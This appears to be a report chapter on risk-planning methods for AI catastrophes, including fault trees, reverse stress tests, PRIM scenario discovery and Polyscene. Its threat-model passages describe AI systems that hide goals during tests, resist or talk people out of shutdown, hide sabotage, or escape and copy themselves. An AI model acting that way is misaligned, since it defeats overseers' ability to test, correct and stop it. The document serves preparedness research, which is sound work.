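The security department might state its top event like this: it is 2035, and an AI system has run the national grid so badly for a month that the power keeps failing, but nobody has been able to shut the system down. The department's members then write down how this came about.

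The department could use a published list to prompt ideas. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of an EU code for AI companies, lists possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to evade oversight, theft of the model, conflict with other AI systems and access to critical infrastructure. The department might arrive at four routes to the catastrophe.

| Route | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
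|---|---|---|
| The system resists | It has goals its operators don't share, hides them during tests and blocks attempts to shut it down | Better tests for deception; strict limits on what the system can reach |
| The system is faulty | It makes serious mistakes that engineers can't find or repair quickly | A simpler system kept ready to replace it |
| An attacker takes over | Someone gains control of the system and locks the operators out | Stronger security; a separate way to cut it off |
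| Several systems clash | Systems from different companies react to one another, and nobody can tell which one to stop | Joint tests; an agreed order for switching systems off |

The attacker's route belongs under cyberattack, because a person decides to cause the harm. The faulty system and the clash are closer to the accidents that had no class of their own among the six threat classes. By starting from one harm, the department looked across classes and found routes that a list of classes could have left out.

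All four routes also require that engineers can no longer run the grid without AI. If they could, they would disconnect the system on the first day. In a fault tree, an OR gate combines the four routes, and an AND gate combines its output with this condition.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the grid will depend on AI in this way by 2035. If it does, the routes have chances of 2%, 4%, 1% and 3%, in the order of the table, and are independent. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 9.7%, and the chance of the catastrophe is half that, about 4.8%. If the department could rule out the faulty system, the most likely route, the chance of the catastrophe would fall to 2.9%. Halving the chance of dependence instead, by making engineers practise manual control, would reduce it to 2.4%. Manual control would also help against routes nobody in the room had thought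 of, if they too relied on the grid's dependence on AI.

### Fishbones and failing banks

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques, many of them from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten that AI companies could use for catastrophic risks. They doubt that fault trees and event trees are enough by themselves, because these diagrams reduce everything to events that either happen or don't, linked in straight chains. A race between companies can instead form a loop, in which one company skips a safety test, its rival skips two, and the first then skips more.

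Two of the techniques they recommend are scenario analysis, which usually reasons forward, and the fishbone diagram, which reasons backward. To draw a fishbone, a group writes the harm at the head of the fish and adds a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people or management. It then keeps asking why or how until the answers stop being useful. In one example, the harm is a failed aeroplane tyre. Under equipment, the group finds that the tyres didn't match, and then that this was because someone had replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

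For an AI company, the head could be an AI agent that avoids being shut down during a test. Koessler and Schuett suggest categories such as the agent's abilities, the researchers and the testing process. Under researchers, the group might ask whether the agent could talk someone out of stopping it. Under the testing process, the group might notice that nobody watches the agent during shift changes. These questions are useful for a company to ask before a test, and they take little time.

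But a fishbone can't show feedback loops either, so it is no better than a fault tree at representing the race between companies. If the group misses a category, it also misses the causes in that category. Koessler and Schuett add that asking "why?" may produce nothing new about problems people have long thought about. They advise companies to use several techniques. Their version of scenario analysis also includes listing emergencies, such as a leaked model, and working out what would follow from each.

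Banking regulators have a backward technique too, called a reverse stress test. In an ordinary solvency stress test, a bank assesses how certain developments would affect its capital. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts from a pre-defined outcome, such as the point at which its business model becomes unviable, and explores what scenarios and circumstances might cause it. Both definitions come from the European Banking Authority's guidelines on stress testing (Better Regulation, *Definitions/taxonomy (para. 9)*, 2018).

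Suppose a bank has lent 100 units, has 8 units of capital and would become unviable if its capital fell below 5. It can afford to lose 3 units. If it loses 40% of the value of each loan that goes bad, it becomes unviable once more than 7.5% of its loans go bad. If it loses 60%, the limit is 5%. The bank can then look for events that could cause either combination, such as a fall in house prices that makes bad loans both more common and more costly.

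The bank's task is easier because its point of failure is a number, and it can work backward from that number with simple arithmetic. No formula connects an AI model's abilities to a coup. But some parts of a government's plan have a measurable limit, such as the number of patients hospitals can treat at once. The department could ask what sort of epidemic would exceed that limit without first deciding how likely one is.

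### Disaster stories for underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose combining imagined catastrophes with the estimates that insurers make. They want to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. For AI, they argue, analysts lack both the probabilities of events and much of the list of events.

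Under the proposal, an agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost, also considering real incidents. The agency combines their estimates into an updated measure of the risk, publishes it with the story, and then writes another story.

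In the simplest version of their mathematics, the total loss up to time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of catastrophes up to then and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If a kind of catastrophe happens once in 200 years on average and costs 1,000 units, it adds 1,000 / 200 = 5 units to the expected loss each year. A kind that nobody has imagined adds nothing to the estimate, however much it adds to the real danger. Each new story can correct part of that error.

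Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers independent of the underwriters, which seems wise because people who have spent weeks on a story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. They also want the stories to be detailed and to identify decisions that could have prevented the disaster. Such detail helps governments see where they could step in, but the underwriters would do better to estimate the probability of a class of similar events than of the exact story.

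Insurers already do part of this work. A US terrorism insurance programme requires them to estimate their losses from a specific imagined attack of a kind that has never happened. But it mainly requires estimates of losses, not of the attack's likelihood, and the underwriters would have to estimate both. Insurers also know which buildings they cover, but they would find it much harder to establish which businesses depend on a particular AI model.

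The mathematical model also assumes that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, and that the record contains everything an underwriter needs. Real organisations lose experienced staff and stop reading old reports, so the proposal would need a permanent office to maintain the collection and money to keep adding to it.

### How many scenarios the EU asks for

The EU now asks AI companies for scenarios that start from a particular risk. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for companies with the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of these companies. Before putting a model on the market, a company has to identify the model's "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

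For each of these risks, the company must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail". The Code sets no minimum number or required length. The European Commission defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which here is to assess or reduce the risk, so each company must decide for itself how many scenarios are enough.

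Asking for scenarios for each risk protects type coverage better than setting a total would, because a company can't write ten stories about cyberattacks and stop there. The Code names four risks that every company must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

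These include three of the six threat classes. Companies also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code mentions concentration of power as an example to consider. But a company that doesn't identify it as a risk of its model needs no scenario for it. Great-power war and the gradual loss of human influence fit the Code even less well, because it covers risks that stem from one company's model. A war could come from the rivalry between two governments, even if each model passed all its tests.

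After writing the scenarios, the company has to model the pathways by which each risk could arise, then estimate the risk's probability and severity, either in words such as "unlikely" or in figures. Most published AI scenario sets give no such estimates. But outsiders may find the work hard to check, because the documentation rules require companies to describe the modelling results to the AI Office but don't list the scenarios as a separate item, and the public gets at most a summary.

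### Explanations that come too easily

Backward reasoning needs a harm to start from. Wright and Goodwin's version makes one easier to choose, since the department can raise the number of deaths from a thousand to a million before anyone knows what might kill so many people. But the department will find only harms to the objectives it has listed. If it lists only lives and electricity, it will miss a future in which one company decides who can stand for election without causing any deaths or power cuts.

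People also readily invent explanations where there are none. Wright and Goodwin give the example of basketball players and fans who believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, which the research they cite found to be false. If a facilitator announces that the grid has failed, the group will come up with a cause, whether or not that cause could really make the grid fail. Psychologists have found in studies of elections and sports matches that explaining an imagined event tends to make people think it more likely, so a group that spends a day on the blackout may come away too worried about blackouts.

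The best check is to go through each route again, this time forward, and ask whether the operator would give an AI system that much control, whether the regulator would allow it, and what people would notice in the meantime. Koessler and Schuett point out that events matching a scenario can serve as a warning, so the department could choose an early sign for each route. For dependence on AI, that sign might be grid operators canceling their manual drills. If operators instead passed the drills every year, the department would have reason to lower its estimate for all four routes.

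Starting from an ending also favours catastrophes with a clear ending, and the gradual loss of human influence may not have one. The department could still describe that loss as a level of an objective, for example by asking what would have to happen for ministers to overrule AI's advice in one case out of 20 by 2035, then one in 1,000, then never. A facilitator has to ask for such slow harms explicitly, because people asked only for the worst thing that could happen will probably think of explosions and epidemics.

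### Shocks kept beside the main scenarios

Wright and Goodwin think the stories would be less coherent if they had to include events with no visible cause in the present, so they recommend collecting these shocks in a separate portfolio. A group can find them by brainstorming, asking specialists about their own fields, or having a "red team" play an enemy who wants to do as much damage as possible. A red team will mostly produce deliberate attacks, so the group also needs the other methods.

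The idea comes from crisis management, which deals with events such as explosions, oil spills and malicious rumours. Wright and Goodwin cite Pearson and colleagues, who observed in 1997 that many organisations prepare only for the crisis they think most likely or most harmful. Pearson and colleagues held that the best-prepared organisations plan for a range of crises that would require different responses.

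That principle is also a good way to shorten the list. The department could group shocks by the response they require. If spies steal a model's weights, an employee leaks them, or a company publishes them and regrets it, the government faces much the same problem because nobody can get the weights back, so one shock could represent all three. Wright and Goodwin suggest filtering shocks by how likely and how harmful they seem, but filtering by likelihood could remove the events that the portfolio was meant to keep.

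GO-Science's 2023 wildcards were a portfolio of this kind. To keep teams from skipping such a list, planners could test every shock in at least two of the main scenarios. With four scenarios and six shocks, this would take as few as 12 tests, compared with 24 to cover every combination. The same shock could have very different results in different scenarios. After a leak, for example, governments that had signed a treaty might warn one another about attacks, while governments in an arms race might keep what they knew to themselves.

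Wright and Goodwin found no guidance in the crisis-management literature on how much an organisation should spend preparing for such a list, or which crises should come first. They consider it impossible to prepare for everything. Organisations also have reasons to spend too little, since the costs are immediate, the benefits are vague and nobody gets credit for preventing a disaster. Wright and Goodwin ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before 11 September 2001.

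## Searching many scenarios for those that break a plan

In a reverse stress test, someone still has to think of the events that could lead to the failure. Planners with a computer model of their situation can leave more of that work to the computer. They generate thousands of futures, find the ones in which a plan fails, and then choose a few to describe as scenarios.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out this approach at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) and called it robust decision making. They argue that any small number of stories about the distant future is "bound to be wrong", and that a plan fitted to the best guess may fail when something surprising happens. They recommend testing plans in hundreds to millions of futures. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of those futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

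### A thousand futures for each plan

Lempert and colleagues sort the material into four groups: actions that decision makers can take, uncertainties they can't control, measures of success, and the relationships that connect these. Suppose the security department wants to prepare for an epidemic that someone starts with AI's help. It could proceed like this:

1. It writes down candidate plans. One is to store vaccines, and another is to spend the same money on monitoring sewage for new pathogens.
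2. It lists the uncertain factors and gives each a range. Detecting the outbreak could take 0 to 40 days, for example, and each patient could infect 1 to 5 other people.
3. It builds a model that calculates the number of deaths from a plan and a value for every factor.
4. It draws 1,000 combinations of values, spread evenly over the ranges, and runs every plan in all of them.
5. It sets a failure threshold, such as 100,000 deaths.
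6. It uses a search algorithm to find conditions that most of a plan's failures have in common.
7. It changes the plan to deal with those conditions, and runs everything again.

The threshold can also be relative. A plan's regret is the gap between its result and the best result that any candidate plan achieves in the same future. If storing vaccines leads to 300,000 deaths in one future and monitoring sewage leads to 290,000, both plans fail the absolute test, but the vaccine plan's regret is only 10,000 deaths. That future does little to help the department choose between the two. However, a department that looked only at regret could overlook the futures in which all its plans fail, which are the ones that call for a new plan.

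Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust. Strategies that set an environmental milestone and adjust later policy to meet it did better, and adding a "safety valve" that relaxes the milestone if meeting it costs too much improved the results further. The researchers then searched for the futures in which this safety-valve strategy did worst, to show what risk remained.

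### Peeling away the successes

The sixth step is scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in a 2010 article. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant explains that it aims to find the conditions under which a policy would have unacceptable results, so that decision makers can hedge against them. The most common algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM).

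PRIM starts with a box that contains all the futures. It tests different ways to cut a thin slice off the box, such as removing the tenth of the futures with the lowest or highest value of some factor, and makes the cut that leaves the highest failure rate among the remaining futures. Suppose the vaccine plan fails in 100 of the 1,000 futures. If the 100 futures with the fastest detection include only one failure, cutting them leaves 99 failures among 900 futures, a failure rate of 11%. If the 100 with the slowest detection include 25 failures, cutting them instead would leave a rate of 8%. PRIM therefore removes the futures with fast detection, then repeats the process. The method is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time. After 18 cuts of a tenth each, about 150 futures remain.

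The department might find a box in which detection takes more than 20 days and each patient infects more than 3.8 others. In scenario discovery, this box is the scenario. It describes a set of possible futures rather than a sequence of events, although the department could write a story set in one of them.

OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, the manual of an energy-planning tool, defines two measures of how well a box describes the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box. Density is the share of the futures inside the box that are failures. If the department's box of 150 futures contains 80 of the 100 failures, its coverage is 80 / 100 = 80%. Its density is 80 / 150, or about 53%, because the vaccine plan works in the other 70 futures in the box.

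Analysts usually have to give up some of one measure to get more of the other. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows this with Bryant and Lempert's data from a study of renewable energy, in which 89 of the 882 futures were failures.

| Box | Factors it restricts | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
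| Wide | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Medium | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Tight | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The policy always fails in the tight box, but that box leaves out almost half of the failures and takes six conditions to describe. EMA Workbench follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing the medium box, then drops the box's fourth condition, the cost of one type of fuel, because that condition could easily reflect chance. When the program repeated the search on ten random resamples of the data, it found the other three factors every time.

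### The failures left outside the box

In the department's example, 20 failures remain among the 850 futures outside the box. The usual next step is to run PRIM again on those 850. A second box may contain most of the 20 failures if they share a cause, such as a pathogen that the stored vaccine doesn't work against, but no simple box will if they have many different causes.

That is what happened with Bryant and Lempert's data. After the wide box, 21 failures remained among 787 futures, and the program found no second box that met its standard. Its best attempt scored 0.35 against a required 0.8. (EMA Workbench calls this score coverage, but 35% of 21 failures isn't a whole number, so it is more likely to be density.)

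Ignoring the failures outside the box could be a bad mistake when planning for catastrophes, even though they make up under 3% of the futures there, because PRIM in its usual form counts every failure equally. Suppose each of the 80 failures in the department's box kills 150,000 people, and each of the 20 outside it kills 5 million. The box then contains 80% of the failures but only about 11% of the deaths. The department could set a second threshold at a million deaths and search separately for futures above it. It could also read through all the failures outside the box, since there are only 20.

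PRIM can also miss a good box. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, point out that it works by hill climbing, always making the cut that looks best at the time. It can therefore get stuck with a box that no single cut improves, even though a different series of cuts would have led to a better one. Other algorithms can describe the same failures differently. EMA Workbench also used CART, which splits the whole space into boxes. Two neighbouring boxes together contained 74 of the 89 failures and restricted only two factors, while PRIM's wide box restricted three.

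Box coverage is narrower than probability coverage, type coverage or plan coverage, because it measures only the share of one plan's failures, in one batch of runs, that fall inside the box. Analysts usually spread the runs evenly over each range, whether or not every part of the range is equally likely, so box coverage isn't a share of probability. For the same reason, a plan that fails in 10% of the runs doesn't necessarily have a 10% chance of failing. A box with 80% coverage can also miss a whole kind of catastrophe, if all the failures of that kind are in the other 20%. Box coverage is closest to plan coverage, since the box shows where a plan fails, but it applies only to futures that the model can produce.

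### Choosing failures that differ

A department that wants to brief ministers or hold an exercise can't use 100 scenarios in which a plan fails. If it picks the four with the most deaths, it may get four versions of the same disaster. So several researchers have worked on choosing a small set of scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible.

*Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) starts from the many combinations that pass a consistency check and looks for a few that are highly consistent and very different from one another. This is more systematic than a vote among experts, but the consistency check can remove a dangerous combination because it seems odd. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) adds a search for failures,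 so the scenarios must strain the policy as well as differ from one another.

One simple way to do this is to start with the worst failure, add the one least like it, then add the one least like either of those, and so on. Suppose the department detects the outbreak on days 38 and 37 in the two deadliest futures, and on day 4 in a third, somewhat less deadly future where the vaccine doesn't work. Ranking by deaths would select the first two, but this method would select the first and third, which reveal two separate weaknesses of the plan.

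The result depends on how the analyst measures similarity. Comparing conditions has the same drawback as in scenario reduction, because two futures that differ in only one vital condition look alike. The department could instead compare what goes wrong, or choose futures that break different plans, so that every plan under consideration fails in at least one scenario. Unlike a covering array, a set chosen this way has to change whenever the plan does.

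### Models that connect AI to catastrophe

Epidemiologists have built models of epidemics for about a century, and the department could borrow one, but these models assume that an outbreak has already started. To learn how AI policy affects the danger, the department would also have to model how faster AI research, stolen model weights and better safeguards change the likelihood and scale of an attack. Nobody has good measurements of most of these effects.

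This is probably the main reason hardly anyone has used robust decision making for AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that the method is widely used for climate and disaster risk, but that its suitability for the most advanced AI "remains largely untested". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends it to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to build. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal to generate tens of thousands of futures for AI think tanks, reports no existing attempt to do this in AI governance. A comment on *Rebooting AI Governance* quotes an older plan with a similar aim. The project behind it, MTAIR, intended to turn a map of hypotheses about AI risk into a model that estimates the probability of particular catastrophes.

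People can play out scenarios in place of a computer model. Girven reports that a RAND team ran 52 two-hour exercises in a year, which took more than 1,400 player-hours. Each exercise was based on one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence. A computer could run 52 futures in moments, but players can respond in ways no programmer foresaw.

Models exist for parts of the problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two approaches. In one, which researchers have applied to cyberattacks, analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each step, and draw many random values to get a range for the yearly damage. In the other, analysts use a network of linked probabilities to judge whether the danger has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response,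 such as a pause.

Jackson and colleagues warn that such models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because each covers a limited selection of scenarios. According to Touzet and colleagues, published examples also tend to cover a single kind of risk, and usually don't follow the whole chain from an AI system's abilities to the harm. For example, a department that searched a model of cyberattacks for failures would find ways for an attack to succeed, but no coups or wars.

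Most of these models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. If an attack has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it has a 25% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent and a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together. But modelling such links takes much more work as inputs are added, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45.

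*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to what robust decision making needs, with a model that connects policy to loss of control. In the model, a company divides its growing computing power among its customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. More capable AI raises the monthly chance of losing control, and safety research lowers it. A regulator wants to keep that chance to about 1% and delay no milestone by more than 12 months, but doesn't know how productive safety research is.

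In Gan's main example, the last AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety, for a total of about 17.2 months. The company needs 18 months to develop the system at full speed and may delay by up to 12 more, so it has at most 30 months. Since 17.2 / 30 is about 0.57, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. Gan found this failure condition with algebra, but it is much like one side of a PRIM box.

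The inputs are judgements. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One of the policies lowers it to 8%, but that figure is only as reliable as the 75%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same model to study agreements to restrain AI. In both studies, the only catastrophe is an AI failure or loss of control, so a million runs could vary its likelihood and timing but would never include an epidemic started deliberately.

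### Ranges and missing mechanisms

The number of failures depends heavily on the ranges chosen in the second step. Suppose the department's plan fails whenever detection takes more than 30 days. If the runs spread detection times evenly from 0 to 40 days, the plan fails in 25% of them. The same plan fails in 50% of runs with a range of 0 to 60 days, and in none with a range of 0 to 25 days. A group that sets narrow ranges can therefore leave a catastrophe out of thousands of runs as easily as a workshop can leave it out of four stories, and the large number of runs may make the analysis look more thorough than it is.

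Leaving a mechanism out of a model can even reverse the advice. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger AI system from the danger of having a system in use, which builds up every month. If development takes twice as long, the first danger stays the same, but people live with each system for longer. If the second danger is 1% a month and safety research makes no progress, the chance of catastrophe from it is 16% over 18 months and 30% over 36 months. Delay helps in Gan's model because it gives researchers time to make AI safer. In a model without the monthly danger, delay would look harmless even if researchers wasted the time.

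In other fields, analysts check such models against past events, as insurers do with floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for catastrophes that haven't happened, and that a small change in an uncertain input can change the results a lot. They suggest using several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the damage while the same policy performs best in both, which may be enough to choose a plan.

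This works only if the models are really different. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that think tanks that adapt the same base model may all fail in the same situation, while think tanks that plan separately will probably make different mistakes. To address this, it proposes that the think tanks coordinate explicitly. It would also help if at least one group built its own model from scratch.

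### Polyscene and the search for different endings

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, present a program that searches through chains of events instead of combinations of numbers. The analyst lists the actors, what each of them wants, and the events that can happen, including what each event requires and what it changes. The analyst also chooses the drivers, which are the outcomes that distinguish one scenario from another, and a maximum number of events. The program then returns one chain of events for every combination of driver outcomes it can reach, without ranking them by likelihood. It applies five tests:

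- Plausible: every action serves the actor's aims or responds to someone else, and the events form a single connected story.
- Consistent: conditions that the analyst has declared incompatible never hold at the same time.
- Relevant: something the organisation cares about has changed by the end.
- Challenging: the ending isn't the one the organisation expects.
- Different: no two scenarios end with the same driver outcomes.

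In a simplified version of Shell's exercise, the events include a war, an embargo and a split in the oil cartel. There are 14 possible chains of up to three events, counting the one in which nothing happens. Polyscene returns two of them. In one, war breaks out, the oil-importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

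Abdelwahed and colleagues then tried it on China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing 65 types of event. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The program took about eight seconds on a laptop to find the eight that could be reached with up to five events. Five pairs of countries were at war in at least one of these scenarios. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

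Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time. But chance is a low standard, since an informed observer in 2021 would have done much better. The researchers also chose the countries, events and rules after the wars had happened, and they offer the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test.

The set covered combinations of wars less well. From 22 to 24 June 2025 all three wars were going on at once, but none of the eight scenarios includes all three. Raising the limit to seven events adds three endings, but each has only two wars. A government that had prepared for each war separately might not have had enough missiles or diplomats for all three at once.

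A second test, on shipping routes, shows how much the results depend on what the analyst puts in. For the Suez Canal, the set included ships diverting from the Red Sea, which began in December 2023, but not the stoppages at European car and tyre factories that followed in January 2024. In the model, a stoppage comes only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the factory's spare stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a higher limit could include it, but they count the same number of endings for Suez with a limit of seven as with five.

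The set also gave the wrong cause for the Red Sea diversion, since the ships in the scenario were avoiding a blocked canal and the real ones were avoiding attacks. That difference may not matter to a manufacturer deciding how many parts to store, but it would matter to a navy deciding whether to escort ships. For the Panama Canal, the set left out the shipping company Maersk's switch to rail because the model had no railway. In the paper's words, the program "can return only what the topic models".

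Neither test involves AI, and some of the rules would exclude certain AI catastrophes. A limit on events favours short chains, so the theft of a model followed by an attack might fit, but a gradual loss of human influence through hundreds of small decisions would not, unless the analyst treated years of such decisions as one event. The rule that events must be connected excludes coincidences, such as a cyberattack during an unrelated war. It also requires every accident to lead to a later action by one of the actors, so it would reject an accident that left nobody able to respond. Analysts can switch off individual rules, and for catastrophes it would be worth running the program both with and without them.

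### Stories written by language models

Language models are trained on far more text than any planning group has read, so they could be a good source of the events and factors that people forget to list. In practice, their usefulness depends a lot on how people prompt them. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, used GPT-4 to write stories about the harm that AI could do to news and information. They already had a list of 50 kinds of harm, grouped into ten broad themes, that earlier researchers had drawn from scenarios written by a varied group of people.

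Barnett and colleagues first gave GPT-4 only the themes and asked for ten stories about each. The stories covered every kind of harm on the list for only one theme, trustworthiness. For most themes, the stories repeated one or two familiar kinds. Nine of the ten stories about well-being involved mental harm and two involved addiction, but none involved physical harm. The researchers then named each of the 50 kinds in the prompt. People who read the resulting stories found most of them plausible, but the variety came from the list, which humans had written.

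Ten stories are a small sample. If GPT-4 included physical harm in 10% of its stories, a set of ten would still miss it about a third of the time. The study also used a model from early 2024, and its prompts didn't ask for anything unusual. Today's models are much more capable and might do better, especially if shown their earlier stories and told not to repeat them. The experiment is good evidence that many stories from one simple prompt can contain few kinds of outcome, but it is weak evidence of how much a language model could contribute at best.

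Language models can also supply the probabilities that a risk model needs. Jackson and colleagues discuss this as a cheap substitute for human experts, who are scarce, and mention promising results in which the models' estimates came close to people's. But they also cite a study that found such estimates biased towards situations that are common in the training data, which an unprecedented catastrophe would not be. They add that the approach is circular, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose dangers the planners want to measure. A language model with a hidden flaw might also be poor at imagining the disasters that the flaw could cause.

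To test for new ideas directly, the security department could give several language models its six threat classes and the mechanisms it has already listed, and ask for stories of catastrophes that fit none of them. Specialists would then check whether each story could really happen and count the new mechanisms per hundred stories. The department could add any mechanism that passed to its own model as a new factor or event, and a search could then combine it with all the others.

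## Whether preparing for a few scenarios prepares for others

A security department may be ready for a catastrophe that no person or program has thought of, if it calls for the same response as one the department has planned for. A family that has practised for a gas leak, for example, could also escape most fires. This is called plan coverage. It is the strongest argument for a small set of scenarios, because four scenarios could prepare a government for dozens of crises if those crises needed only a few kinds of response.

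### When one plan works for several disasters

Preparing for a few scenarios helps with others only if the planned response is useful in the crisis that actually happens. Spare hospital beds would help after an epidemic or a bombing, but a stock of one vaccine helps against only one disease. If the response fits badly, the government needs time to adapt it. The early harm also has to be reversible, or at least survivable, so that the government can try again if it fails at first.

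Being able to try again greatly raises the chance of success. Say a plan has a 60% chance of ending a crisis that nobody foresaw. A government that can fail twice and still try again, with the same independent chance each time, succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the first failure is final, the probability stays at 60%.

Responding quickly matters because many harms grow over time. If infections double every five days, a government that takes 30 days to adapt its plan faces 64 times as many infections as at the start, compared with four times as many if it takes 10 days. Practising for a different epidemic can therefore be useful if it helps the right people meet and adapt the plan 20 days sooner.

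An AI catastrophe may leave no time to adapt and no chance to try again. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, the AI system hides its sabotage, so officials might not notice the crisis until it was too late to stop it. An escaped system that doubled its number of copies every six hours could have about a million in five days, if it found enough computers. Nobody could recover from human extinction, and a group that had used AI to seize power could prevent others from taking it back.

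Many AI crises would be less extreme than an irreversible catastrophe. Engineers can restore a hacked power grid, and an engineered epidemic might take weeks to spread. The shared response to irreversible catastrophes has to be prevention. Better security at AI companies, for example, would make models harder to steal, whether the thief planned a cyberattack, an epidemic or a coup.

### Shell and the oil shock

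Shell's planners expected an oil disruption in 1975, when producing countries were due to renegotiate how much their governments earned from oil. It came in autumn 1973, after an embargo. Their scenarios had the wrong date and trigger, but they were right that oil would become much more expensive.

Much of the planners' advice didn't depend on what triggered the shock. Wack recalls that they warned exploration and production managers that Shell would lose most of its drilling concessions, and told those in refining and transport to expect slow growth. They also simulated the shock before, during and after an economic downturn. In two "phantom" scenarios, they delayed it by 5 and 15 years to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. AI planners could easily copy both exercises.

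How much the scenarios helped Shell is disputed. strategy+business credits them with warning the company's managing directors before the crisis. The first oil-price scenarios had indeed reached senior executives by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review. But most of Shell's decision centres didn't act on the 1972 set at first, and Wack admits that only the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. The historian Madureira praises Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and James Akins for guessing what was coming, but says their predictions "almost succeeded".

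We can't know how Shell would have handled the 1973 oil shock without scenarios, and the main account comes from the person who led the scenario work. The case is good evidence that a plan can still work when it is wrong about when and why a shock happens. It is weaker evidence on whether a plan for one kind of disaster works for another. Shell also had years to adjust, and its losses were mostly financial.

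### Ready for flu

The UK relied on its plans for pandemic flu to cover other pandemics, with the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". From 2005 until Covid-19, its risk assessments described pandemic flu as the most significant civil emergency the country faced. The first report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, as soon as it had to use it.

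The government's 2019 assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease:

| | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of the response | Not counted, because it was too hard to predict | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Covid spread on the scale of the influenza scenario, but it called for the testing, tracing and isolation that officials associated with small outbreaks. No scenario in the set combined a huge epidemic with contact tracing. Hallett found that if officials had considered the two kinds of outbreak together, they could have had a tracing system ready to expand.

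The preparations had some value. Hallett commends the 2011 strategy for trying to balance health against the effects on society and the economy, and for recognising that the impact would depend on the disease, hospital capacity and public behaviour. The strategy also included advice on hygiene and limiting close contact. But it had no adequate plan for mass tracing, border screening or quarantine, and officials hadn't assessed how a lockdown would affect the economy.

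Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid arrived, told the inquiry that assuming nobody could stop the spread was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of them would die, which is up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Preparation meant planning to cope with deaths on that scale rather than to prevent them.

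If Hancock is right, the UK could have been much better prepared even with influenza as its only scenario, if officials had asked how to keep a pandemic from spreading. A second scenario, in which a coronavirus spread as widely as influenza, would still have helped by forcing officials to ask how many people they could trace. Hallett considers such an outbreak foreseeable after the smaller outbreaks of SARS and MERS.

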